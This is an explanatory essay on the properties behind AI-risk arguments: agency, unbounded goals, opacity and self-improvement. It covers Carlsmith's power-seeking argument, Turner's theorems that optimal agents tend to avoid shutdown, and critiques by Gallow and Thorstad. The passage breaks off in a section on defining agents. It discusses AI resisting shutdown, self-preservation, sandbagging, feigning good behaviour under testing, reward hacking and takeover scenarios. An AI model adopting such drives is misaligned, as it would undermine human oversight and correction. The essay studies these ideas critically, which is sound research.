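# Agency, unbounded goals, opacity and self-improvement: the properties behind arguments about AI risk

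## Which properties are said to make AI dangerous?

Some researchers argue that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most versions of the argument start from properties that engineers might give a system for ordinary commercial reasons, or that training might produce unintentionally, and do not require the AI to have malicious intent. The arguments rely mainly on four properties: agency, unbounded goals, opacity and self-improvement.

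Agency is the degree to which a system chooses actions for their expected effects, with little outside direction. A lawn sprinkler on a timer has almost none, even though it runs unsupervised. A gardener told only to have the beds in flower by June has a good deal, since she decides what to plant and how to deal with slugs.

An unbounded goal always gives its holder reason to do more, whether in amount, time, reach or certainty. Getting as rich as possible has no end point, unlike filling a bath. Even a modest aim such as locking the front door can become unbounded if the person needs to be surer each time and keeps going back to check.

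Opacity means that observers can't tell, with the tools they have, why a system acts as it does. A watchmaker can open a slow clock and point to the wheel responsible, but nobody can explain in that way how a person recognises a friend across the street, even though people do it reliably.

Finally, self-improvement means that an AI system helps make itself or its successors more capable, much as a machine shop uses its lathes to cut parts for more precise lathes.

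### Models, policies and goals

Most current AI systems consist of a trained model and some ordinary software around it. The model is a very large collection of numbers, which a training program adjusts little by little until the model's outputs score well on some measure. By itself, the model only turns an input into an output. The surrounding software feeds it instructions, runs the commands it produces, returns the results and stores notes. This loop allows a model that produces text to book a flight. A model that is harmless in one setting may be consequential in another. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for AI, drafted by experts and published by the European Commission, covers only models, but it asks companies to consider the software a model may be used with and the computing power available when it runs.

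A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses two chess programs to show how policies can differ. One is a neural network that proposes a move immediately, so any planning is implicit in what it has learned. The other searches a tree of possible continuations before it moves. Both have a policy, and an opponent might not be able to tell them apart.

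In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards the system by scoring what it does, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The finished model may not hold a goal, and if it does, that goal may not match the score. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) uses a maze to show how such criteria can differ. The system's own goal may be to get out as soon as possible, while a competition ranks entrants by how few squares they revisit, and the trainer's hints point towards the shortest route. All three favour the same path in some mazes but not in others.

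Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI system can end up pursuing the wrong goal. Goal misspecification occurs when the stated goal is faulty and can be interpreted in ways people did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the goal is stated perfectly. The system learns a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing, so the difference shows only in use.

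Three more terms describe what a system might do. Capability is what it can do when it tries or has a good prompt. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Affordances are the tools, permissions and access through which it can affect the world. A locksmith has the capability to open her neighbour's door but may have little propensity to do so, and without her picks she lacks the affordances. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, as an example of a propensity and its access to tools as an example of an affordance.

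An extreme case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances, or ways to act on the world. Few AI systems are so limited. Bengio and colleagues, who give this example, point out that even an AI on a sealed-off computer can affect the world through the people who read its output.

### What the published lists contain

Several authors have listed the properties that matter for safety. They had different purposes, which explain much of what each list includes.

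The oldest of the six accounts compared here predicts how a goal-seeking system would behave. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a conference paper printed in 2008, argues that such a system would develop "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. The system would improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. He argues that without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

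He also expects such systems to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which scores outcomes. A talk of the same name, published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), explains that a robot that can play both chess and checkers needs a utility function because it has to weigh one game against the other before it acts.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues catalogued design features that affect safety. They thought safety research had focused too much on reinforcement-learning agents, and they wanted developers to see which of their choices matter. Their survey lists ten features already known to be relevant. Four are internal to the system: how far people can interpret its goals and behaviour, whether it persists for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it is disposed to modify itself. Another four concern how the system's surroundings influence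 it, including whether an operator can interrupt or correct it. The remaining two are whether the system is physically embodied and whether people rely on it to prevent harm. A second, more exploratory part of the survey adds dozens of features that could prove relevant, such as how often a system receives inputs and how it discounts future rewards.

Carlsmith's (2021) list is much shorter, because it serves as the first premise of a longer argument for catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining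 or keeping power over humans would bring about. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that the objectives are long-term or constant, that the system maximises a utility function, or that it can modify itself.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes growing agency through four characteristics: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. The paper ranks a search engine low on agency because the user still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the literature review. It ranks a system that needs only the topic higher. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics to explain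 what agents add to the risks of chatbots. A chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, and say it depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They then discuss the dangers they expect from highly agentic systems, especially self-preservation.

The EU list is the longest. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. An appendix to the code's safety chapter lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances or other circumstances. Companies that sign the code use this list to work out which risks their most advanced models could pose.

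| List | What it is a list of | Agency | Goals without limit | Opacity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Drives expected in goal-seeking systems | Assumed at the outset | No entry; resource-seeking follows from other goals | No entry | Yes, as a drive |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Design features relevant to safety | In parts: models of the world, several dimensions of goals | No entry; proposal for a cap on the goal | Yes | Yes, as a disposition to self-modify |
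| Carlsmith | Conditions for one argument | Yes, as agentic planning | Long-term objectives not assumed | No entry | Self-modification not assumed |
| Chan and colleagues | Characteristics that increase agency | Yes, all four entries | No entry; long-term planning is nearest | No entry | No entry |
| Bengio and colleagues | Factors in agency, and resulting dangers | Yes, through three factors | No entry; a short planning horizon as a safeguard | No entry among the factors | Yes, as a means to other goals |
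| European Commission, code of practice | Sources of systemic risk | Yes, as autonomous operation and "goal-pursuing" | No entry; long-horizon planning is nearest | Yes, as lack of explainability or transparency | Yes, including automated AI research |

Every row includes goals and planning, though sometimes only as an assumption. Four of the six include self-improvement, but they treat it differently. Omohundro and Bengio and colleagues describe it as something a goal-seeking system would do because it helps with almost any goal, while the EU's drafters treat it as a capability that companies should look for. Carlsmith's premises don't require self-improvement, so evidence that it has stalled would not by itself refute his argument.

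Opacity has its own entry in only two lists, both meant for people who build or oversee systems. That audience makes sense because opacity makes harmful behavior harder to notice in time, though it does not cause it. The EU's drafters put opacity among the affordances and circumstances, next to weak security and the number of users, rather than among capabilities or propensities.

More surprisingly, none of the lists includes unbounded goals. Most include a long planning horizon, but that is a different property. Saving for a pension takes forty years and has a definite end, while a trader who wants as much profit as possible by five o'clock has a short horizon and no limit. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues come closest when they propose that the function a system maximises should have a peak beyond which further effort is futile, so that the system has a reason to stop. The omission matters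 particularly for Omohundro's robot, because the argument seems to depend on some unboundedness that isn't listed. A robot that wanted to win one game of chess, and was content with a good chance of winning, would have little use for other people's computers.

Only Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list persistence. They include it because a system that runs for months without a reset has more time to drift from its specification, meet conditions unlike those of its training, or carry out a long strategy that its operator has overlooked. The term "self-model" also appears only once, but other sources describe similar properties. The EU list includes "self-reasoning", which covers a model's ability to reason about itself and to know whether it is being evaluated. Carlsmith's strategically aware planner can work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, which seems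 to require some representation of itself.

The overlap between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the papers draw on others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite Omohundro for the disposition to self-modify, and Bengio and colleagues cite both Omohundro and Carlsmith. An idea that appears in every list may have been taken from an earlier one. The lists are good guides to what people worry about, but they don't establish whether those worries apply to any actual system.

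### What a good measure must do

Finding out whether it does requires measuring the properties, which is harder than measuring whether a model can solve equations. A test of goal-directedness, for instance, should measure goal-directedness rather than general skill. These are hard to separate because models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at many, and a model may fail a fifty-step task only because it made an arithmetic error at step twelve. One check is to compare the new scores with the same models' scores on unrelated tests of ability. If general ability predicts the new scores almost perfectly, the new test adds little information.

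The results should also be similar across tasks. If a model scores as strongly goal-directed when it stacks blocks but weakly goal-directed when it schedules meetings, the score probably describes the tasks more than the model. The score should also predict behavior that matters, such as what the system does when it has real permissions and nobody is watching. This requirement is the hardest to check, because the most worrying behavior is rare and no responsible tester wants to cause it for real.

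The European Commission's code similarly requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary scientific usage, internal validity means that the result really comes from the thing under test, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. The code's glossary defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, computer code and conditions. This is a weaker requirement than agreement across tasks, since a bad test can give the same misleading answer every time. The code also asks evaluators to guard against under-elicitation, where poor prompting or missing tools hide what a model can do, and "sandbagging", where the model deliberately underperforms. One clear success is strong evidence that a model has a capability. Propensities are harder to assess because they concern how a model usually behaves, and a model that recognises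 a test may behave unusually well in it.

One example of the whole procedure comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out a plan in which the group starts with the outcome it fears, catastrophic conflict between AI agents, and asks which properties would make a system more likely to start or escalate such a conflict. One candidate is spite, a preference for frustrating the preferences of others. Another is punitiveness, the tendency to punish wrongdoers out of proportion. The researchers have to distinguish punitiveness from legitimate deterrence, or the test will count against behaviour that people want.

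Taylor says that a system has a preference only if the system acts on that preference across a wide range of contexts, including contexts unlike its training. To test for this, the group trains a model in one experiment to behave spitefully in simple games based on the prisoner's dilemma, then looks for spite in other settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. To check the test methods themselves, Taylor suggests comparing different methods for the same property and, where they disagree, seeing which one better predicts behaviour in new contexts. Researchers should also check whether a small change of wording alters the result, and search for outputs on which the method gives the wrong answer. Taylor concedes that nobody can simulate a high-stakes conflict faithfully enough to confirm that the findings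 would apply to a real one, and aims only to predict behaviour within the range of contexts that researchers can check.

### Three senses of "separable"

Many proposals for safer AI keep one property and drop another. For example, a system might be highly capable without being an agent, or it might be an agent that cannot improve itself. Whether such systems are possible depends on which sense of "possible" is meant.

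Two properties are separable in the weakest sense if someone can describe, without contradiction, a case of one without the other. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which run for long stretches without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. The robots have plenty of autonomy but, according to Chan and colleagues, no agency.

In a stronger sense, two properties are separable only if a working system has one without the other. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an agentic planner without strategic awareness, because it models only the board. So engineers have already built a system that plans without understanding power, at least for Go. Bengio and colleagues propose something far more ambitious, an AI with general scientific ability but no agency.

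The last sense is statistical and concerns whether two properties vary independently across existing systems. Among a few dozen released models, for example, those that plan furthest ahead might nearly always be those that work longest without supervision. A customer who wanted the planning would then usually get the autonomy too, and a researcher who found more accidents among these models would struggle to tell which property was responsible. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a simpler warning against inferring causes from such patterns, noting that an AI system's price may correlate with its safety but does not make it safe.

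Answering the question in one sense does not settle it in the others. AlphaGo is poor evidence that a system able to run a company could plan equally well while knowing nothing about power, and a strong correlation among today's models does not show that nobody will build an exception. Carlsmith suggests that even if other designs are possible in principle, the most efficient way to develop systems for valuable tasks may produce strategically aware planners.

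## How do these properties lead to danger in the arguments?

Carlsmith's suggestion that developers may end up building strategically aware planners is part of a six-step argument that ends with humanity permanently losing power to AI systems by 2070. Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have come true. In the argument, systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness become dangerous when they are misaligned, meaning that they behave in unintended ways because of a problem with their objectives. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its camera is broken is not misaligned, since the fault is in its camera and not its objectives.

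| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
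| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defends each number briefly. Planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks that people want to automate, though collections of narrow tools might do the same work. The 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems depends partly on how easy it is to recognise unsafe ones, because the difficulty matters less if they are obviously unsafe. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release, and thinks that penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. But a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, or a company might release it despite the risk because a rival would otherwise do so first.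 The trillion-dollar threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the disempowerment of everyone, and people would have strong reasons to intervene before the harm grew that large.

Carlsmith published the total of about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for the separate steps. Doubling the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, would be enough to double the total. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers. He also worried that splitting a forecast into many steps lowers the total, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. A version with only three steps again gave about 5%, but he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then,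 so the check is weak.

### Why a system would seek power

The argument depends on a link between having faulty objectives and seeking power. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between the two with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns. During certain storms, a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to the first town. The second town may suffer badly, but engineers can fix the problem. It would be far worse if the system also broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped the engineers from taking it off the grid.

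Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Omohundro's list of drives was an early version, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more generally in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list contains self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. In an old example of the same reasoning, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

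Bostrom combines this with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both claims are right, intelligence alone won't give a machine decent aims, and even a harmless-sounding aim may bring it into conflict with people.

Carlsmith makes a narrower claim, which is only that systems that already plan, with strategic awareness, in pursuit of problematic objectives will by default seek power in some unintended way. He treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might, for instance, produce a grid controller that pursues the wrong objective but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because the controller would understand that more power would help it and would have to ignore that fact every time it made a plan, which he compares to "a delicate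 dance".

Training can teach AI systems to take control of resources even when nobody directly rewards them for it. Carlsmith describes a small piece of evidence for this, an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could reach them. However, the game was competitive, nobody tried to discourage hoarding, and Carlsmith isn't sure how much planning the players did.

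Human behaviour seems to count against instrumental convergence, since most people plan and understand power but don't try to rule the world. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with how hard power is to get. Few people will devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also have roughly equal abilities, live under laws, and care about ethical limits for their own sake. A much more capable system might gain power easily, and nobody can assume that it would care about the same limits.

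### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

These arguments are informal, and sceptics have suspected their proponents of merely projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded with mathematical proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy maximises reward over time, with later rewards discounted to some degree.

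A small example shows how the result works. An agent must choose once between two doors. The left door leads to state A, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a hub, from which the agent can move to B or C and stay there forever. Nobody knows the reward function, so suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. A far-sighted agent cares only about where it ends up, because one step in the hub makes no difference in the long run. It goes left if A has the highest reward and right if B or C does. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent goes right with probability 2/3. If the hub leads to n end states, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten states and 99.9% for a thousand.

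In this example, the agent goes right more often only because its favourite state is more often on the right, not because it values options for their own sake.

The planning horizon matters too. Let γ (gamma) be the discount rate, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. A completely short-sighted agent, with γ = 0, compares only A with the hub itself, and goes right half the time. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of going right is

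(1 − γ)/2 + γ·n/(n + 1).

With two states behind the hub and γ = 0.5, this gives about 58%. The preference for the hub therefore grows steadily as the agent looks further ahead.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a given state, they take the best result it could get from there under each of many reward functions, and average those results. In the example, the average is 1/2 at A, where the agent gets whatever reward is there, and 2/3 at the hub, where it can choose the better of two rewards, so the right door leads to more power in this sense.

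The theorems don't require random rewards, because they start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. "Most reward functions" means most of these rearrangements. If going left is best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right best, so the reward functions that favour the left cannot outnumber those that favour the right.

The main theorem extends this to any environment in which one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Being switched off is often a single state that the agent can't leave, whereas an agent that stays on can still reach many states. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most reward functions such agents would avoid shutdown, and would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

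However, optimal agents don't always head for the state with more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over goals, so a state can have high power because a minority of goals do very well there, even if most goals would do better elsewhere.

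### Beyond perfectly optimal agents

Real systems are almost never optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. These settings could be a reward function or any other input that affects what the procedure chooses.

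Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders, and Pac-Man survives in four of them. Each order that makes death the best outcome can be changed to favor a fruit in two ways, by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct counterparts that lead to the larger set, the settings that lead to the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to 1. This gives the same fraction, n/(n + 1), as the example of the two doors, but the result also covers procedures that learn by trial and error and make mistakes.

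The condition is so broad that it covers a procedure that picks an outcome at random. Such a procedure keeps Pac-Man alive two times out of three, although nobody would say that it is trying to survive. The theorem establishes a tendency across settings, but not whether anything inside the system should be called seeking.

What the procedure chooses between also matters. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old adventure game with five possible moves, Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure that scores each opening move and takes the highest. Only one of the five moves is "down", so under most scorings the procedure doesn't choose it. If going down were the only way to avoid death, the character would usually die. A procedure that scored final outcomes instead would usually keep the character alive, because most outcomes require survival. Power-seeking therefore depends on choosing actions for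 their later effects, which is a large part of what agency means.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. DQN, a method from 2015, can't find its way out of the game's first room, so no choice of reward will make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far more of the game, and changing the reward can send it to different places. They think the agents of 2022 were safe because they weren't competent enough to learn how to avoid shutdown, not because they lacked a reason to. They acknowledge that this part is speculation, but it can be tested, since it predicts that the tendency to avoid shutdown should grow with ability.

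### From reward functions to trained systems

Applying these theorems to an actual AI system requires an assumption about how it got its goals. The theorems count reward functions, and a count becomes a probability only if the reward functions are about equally likely. But developers choose rewards deliberately. For example, a company that wants its system to switch off on request will try to reward that behavior.

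The example of the two doors shows roughly how much such effort might help. Let A stand for being switched off, and suppose that the designers manage to give it a reward of 0.9, while every other reward is still a random number between 0 and 1. With two states behind the hub, the far-sighted agent now resists shutdown in 19% of cases instead of 67%. With ten states the figure is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. The designers' effort helps very little when there are many alternatives, because at least one of them will probably have a reward above 0.9 by chance. But the calculation underestimates what designers can do, because it treats the other rewards as unrelated. A designer who penalises disobedience in general lowers the reward of many undesirable outcomes at once.

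Turner has also expressed reservations. He and his colleagues noted that some reward functions are more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though he thought bad incentives might still be hard to avoid. A footnote in his 2022 paper with Tadepalli raises a more basic doubt, citing his argument that training doesn't necessarily produce a system that aims at reward. If he is right, we couldn't infer what a system wants even from perfect knowledge of its reward function, and we could learn little about what it wants from the fraction of reward functions that favour survival.

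Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the connection could still hold, because different reward settings would presumably train different internal goals into a system, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. The training process as a whole might then be retargetable, even if the system never pursues reward itself. They say that their results do not prove that anyone will build a misaligned, power-seeking AI. The theorems do show that a preference for open options can arise from the structure of an environment alone, which answers the charge that the whole idea is a projection of human psychology. They don't give the probability that a particular trained model will resist shutdown.

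### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Philosophers have attacked a different part of the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom goes from claiming that something would be useful to claiming that agents will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Whether an agent should pursue something also depends on the costs, risks and alternatives.

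He gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would only make the person wait longer.

Gallow then considers the case where nobody knows anything about the agent's desires. He represents desires by assigning a number to every way the world could be, draws these numbers at random, and works out which choices a perfectly rational agent would make. He looks for biases, meaning choices that such an agent makes more often than chance. If there are five options, for example, an agent biased towards one of them picks it more than a fifth of the time.

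Gallow finds three biases in an agent's choices. The agent favours choices that leave less to chance, because a gamble averages over good and bad results and so is seldom the best option. It also tends to preserve its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to prefer choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

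The preference for later choices agrees with the example of the two doors. The disagreement over survival seems to come partly from what each model lets the agent care about. In the simplest models of Turner and colleagues, shutdown is one state with one reward, and the agent can reach other outcomes only by avoiding it. Gallow's agent can care about anything, including the many ways the world might go after it is shut down. For example, an agent that wants a forest to grow may be content to be switched off once the trees are planted.

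Some of Gallow's opponents reply that a superintelligence would face few drawbacks in acquiring resources and technology, so it would pursue them where a human would not bother. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of desires that were supposed to be unknown. His answer works against Bostrom's argument, which assumes we don't know the agent's goals. It is less effective against Carlsmith, whose prediction is about systems that companies have trained for useful work and whose objectives have gone wrong in some way. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire, but he sets the point aside. His results therefore describe trained models no better than the theorems do.

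Of the items on Bostrom's list, goal preservation fares best in Gallow's analysis, but it has critics too. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant answers that AI systems may protect their goals whether or not rationality requires it. A system could judge all future events by its current values, and any change to those values would then look like a loss. The participant thinks developers will probably build such systems, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not.

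### How much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that Carlsmith needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with many of Thorstad's own goals, and he hopes to receive his salary each month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want more power without wanting to obliterate every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere.

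The theorems don't settle this question either, because an agent that prefers having two options to having one may still refuse to harm anyone, even to gain a thousand options.

People often fill the gap by saying that AI systems will probably be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. For the argument to work, the system must either give far too little weight to human disempowerment or value something else so much that it outweighs every human loss.

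Thorstad grants that training goes wrong. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such failures come mainly from very simple systems with crude goals, and that modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused to give people tumours and explained why.

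The conversation is weak evidence because it shows only that the model is capable of recognising a monstrous plan when someone describes it. Carlsmith's argument concerns propensity, or what a system does when a harmful shortcut comes up in the middle of a long task and nobody has asked about ethics. Thorstad's distinction between degrees of power-seeking is stronger, and it bears directly on Carlsmith's numbers. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that damage on the scale of a trillion dollars would grow into the loss of all human power, and his explanation of that figure mainly considers whether people would respond in time. Anyone persuaded by Thorstad would lower the figure because the systems might not seek that much power.

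Neither side has shown how often trained systems would accept great harm to gain power. Carlsmith says instrumental convergence is one of the parts of his argument where abstract concepts are most likely to mislead, because a system may plan well enough to fit a loose definition of agency but not consistently enough to justify predicting that it will seek power.

### What remains when each property is removed

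The table shows how Carlsmith's argument changes when a system lacks one of the four main properties, or one of the other two conditions in his premises. This is one way to judge how much the argument depends on each.

| Property removed | Effect on the argument | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Fails, because no system plans to gain power | People misuse the system or trust it too much |
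| Unbounded goals | Weaker, mainly in the step from some power to total power | Limited power grabs, and resistance to shutdown until a task is done |
| Opacity | Weaker, because testers can see bad objectives before release | Companies knowingly release dangerous systems |
| Self-improvement | All six steps remain, but probably unfold more slowly | Failures that build up faster than people correct them |
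| Strategic awareness | Mostly fails, because the system doesn't understand how power would help | Local damage, and grabbing habits learned in training |
| Advanced capability | Attempts to gain power probably fail | Smaller accidents that people can contain |

Removing agency weakens the argument most, because both the theorems and Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence concern systems that choose actions for their consequences. Carlsmith doesn't count a program that writes an excellent business plan on request as an agentic planner, because it doesn't produce the plan to further an objective of its own. The program can still be part of something dangerous if a person carries out the plan, since the person then supplies the missing agency.

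The effect of removing unbounded goals is harder to judge. Gallow's milk-fetching agent has a modest goal with a clear end. It has some reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the shop, because it couldn't then deliver the milk, but no reason to take over the shop. The conflict with its owner lasts twenty minutes, but it could last much longer if the agent kept trying to become more certain that the milk had arrived. Whether designers can reliably limit how certain an agent tries to be, as well as how much it tries to get, is a separate question.

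Opacity matters here mainly because a dangerous system may look safe enough to release. Even perfect transparency would help only if people acted on what they saw. Carlsmith expects carelessness and competitive pressure to lead some people to deploy systems despite knowing the risks.

Self-improvement is the least necessary of the four properties. It is central to I. J. Good's older argument for an "intelligence explosion", but Carlsmith treats it only as something that could increase the danger. If AI systems increasingly automate their own development, people would have less time to learn from early failures, and a lead of a few months would be a larger advantage. Without self-improvement, a series of smaller accidents might lead to recalls, new laws and better methods before anything irreversible happened. They might not if companies kept releasing more capable systems without solving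 the underlying problem.

Some serious harms need none of the four properties. Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, where the danger comes from human goals. A government could search private messages for signs of dissent with a simple classifier that its engineers fully understand. A fraudster could use a voice-imitation program to persuade someone's grandmother to transfer her savings. A hospital could rely on a short scoring formula that underestimates the risk to patients it was never tested on. None of these programs makes plans, has unbounded goals or improves itself, and making them fully transparent would not prevent the harm.

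## What makes an AI system an agent?

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems being agents, but there is no agreed test for which systems are. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that the leading AI companies emphasise different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes a language model directing its own work and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions. An older one, from a textbook, covers anything that people can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, which easily includes a thermostat.

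Four examples help show where the definitions disagree. A thermostat turns on a heater when the room falls below 20°C. A chess engine searches through possible continuations. A chat model only answers questions in text. In a coding agent, a similar model can also read and change files, run programs and see the results.

### Predicting a system from its goals

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways to study a system. People can examine its physical properties (the physical stance), consider how someone designed it to work (the design stance), or ascribe beliefs and desires to it (the intentional stance). On this view, an agent is a system whose behavior people predict best by taking the intentional stance.

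Nobody can work through by hand the millions of positions a chess engine will examine, but anyone who assumes that the engine wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Assuming that a thermostat wants to keep a room warm adds little. Someone who knows that its switch closes below 20°C can make all the same predictions, and can also predict what happens when a wire comes loose.

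A chat model falls somewhere between them. Assuming that it is trying to be helpful lets us predict the tone of its answers quite well, but not which facts it will get wrong. The stance becomes hard to avoid with agents that carry out whole tasks. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

But almost anything can be described in terms of goals. Abel and colleagues mention a rock that "wants" to roll downhill, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting and so "wants" that setting. A mathematical version of this problem arises when a researcher tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. Any behaviour is optimal for a function that gives zero reward to everything, so the researcher needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to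 rule that function out. Dennett's principle is usefulness, but what is useful depends partly on who is predicting, since an electrician has less need than a child to attribute desires to a thermostat.

### Acting differently when the effects differ

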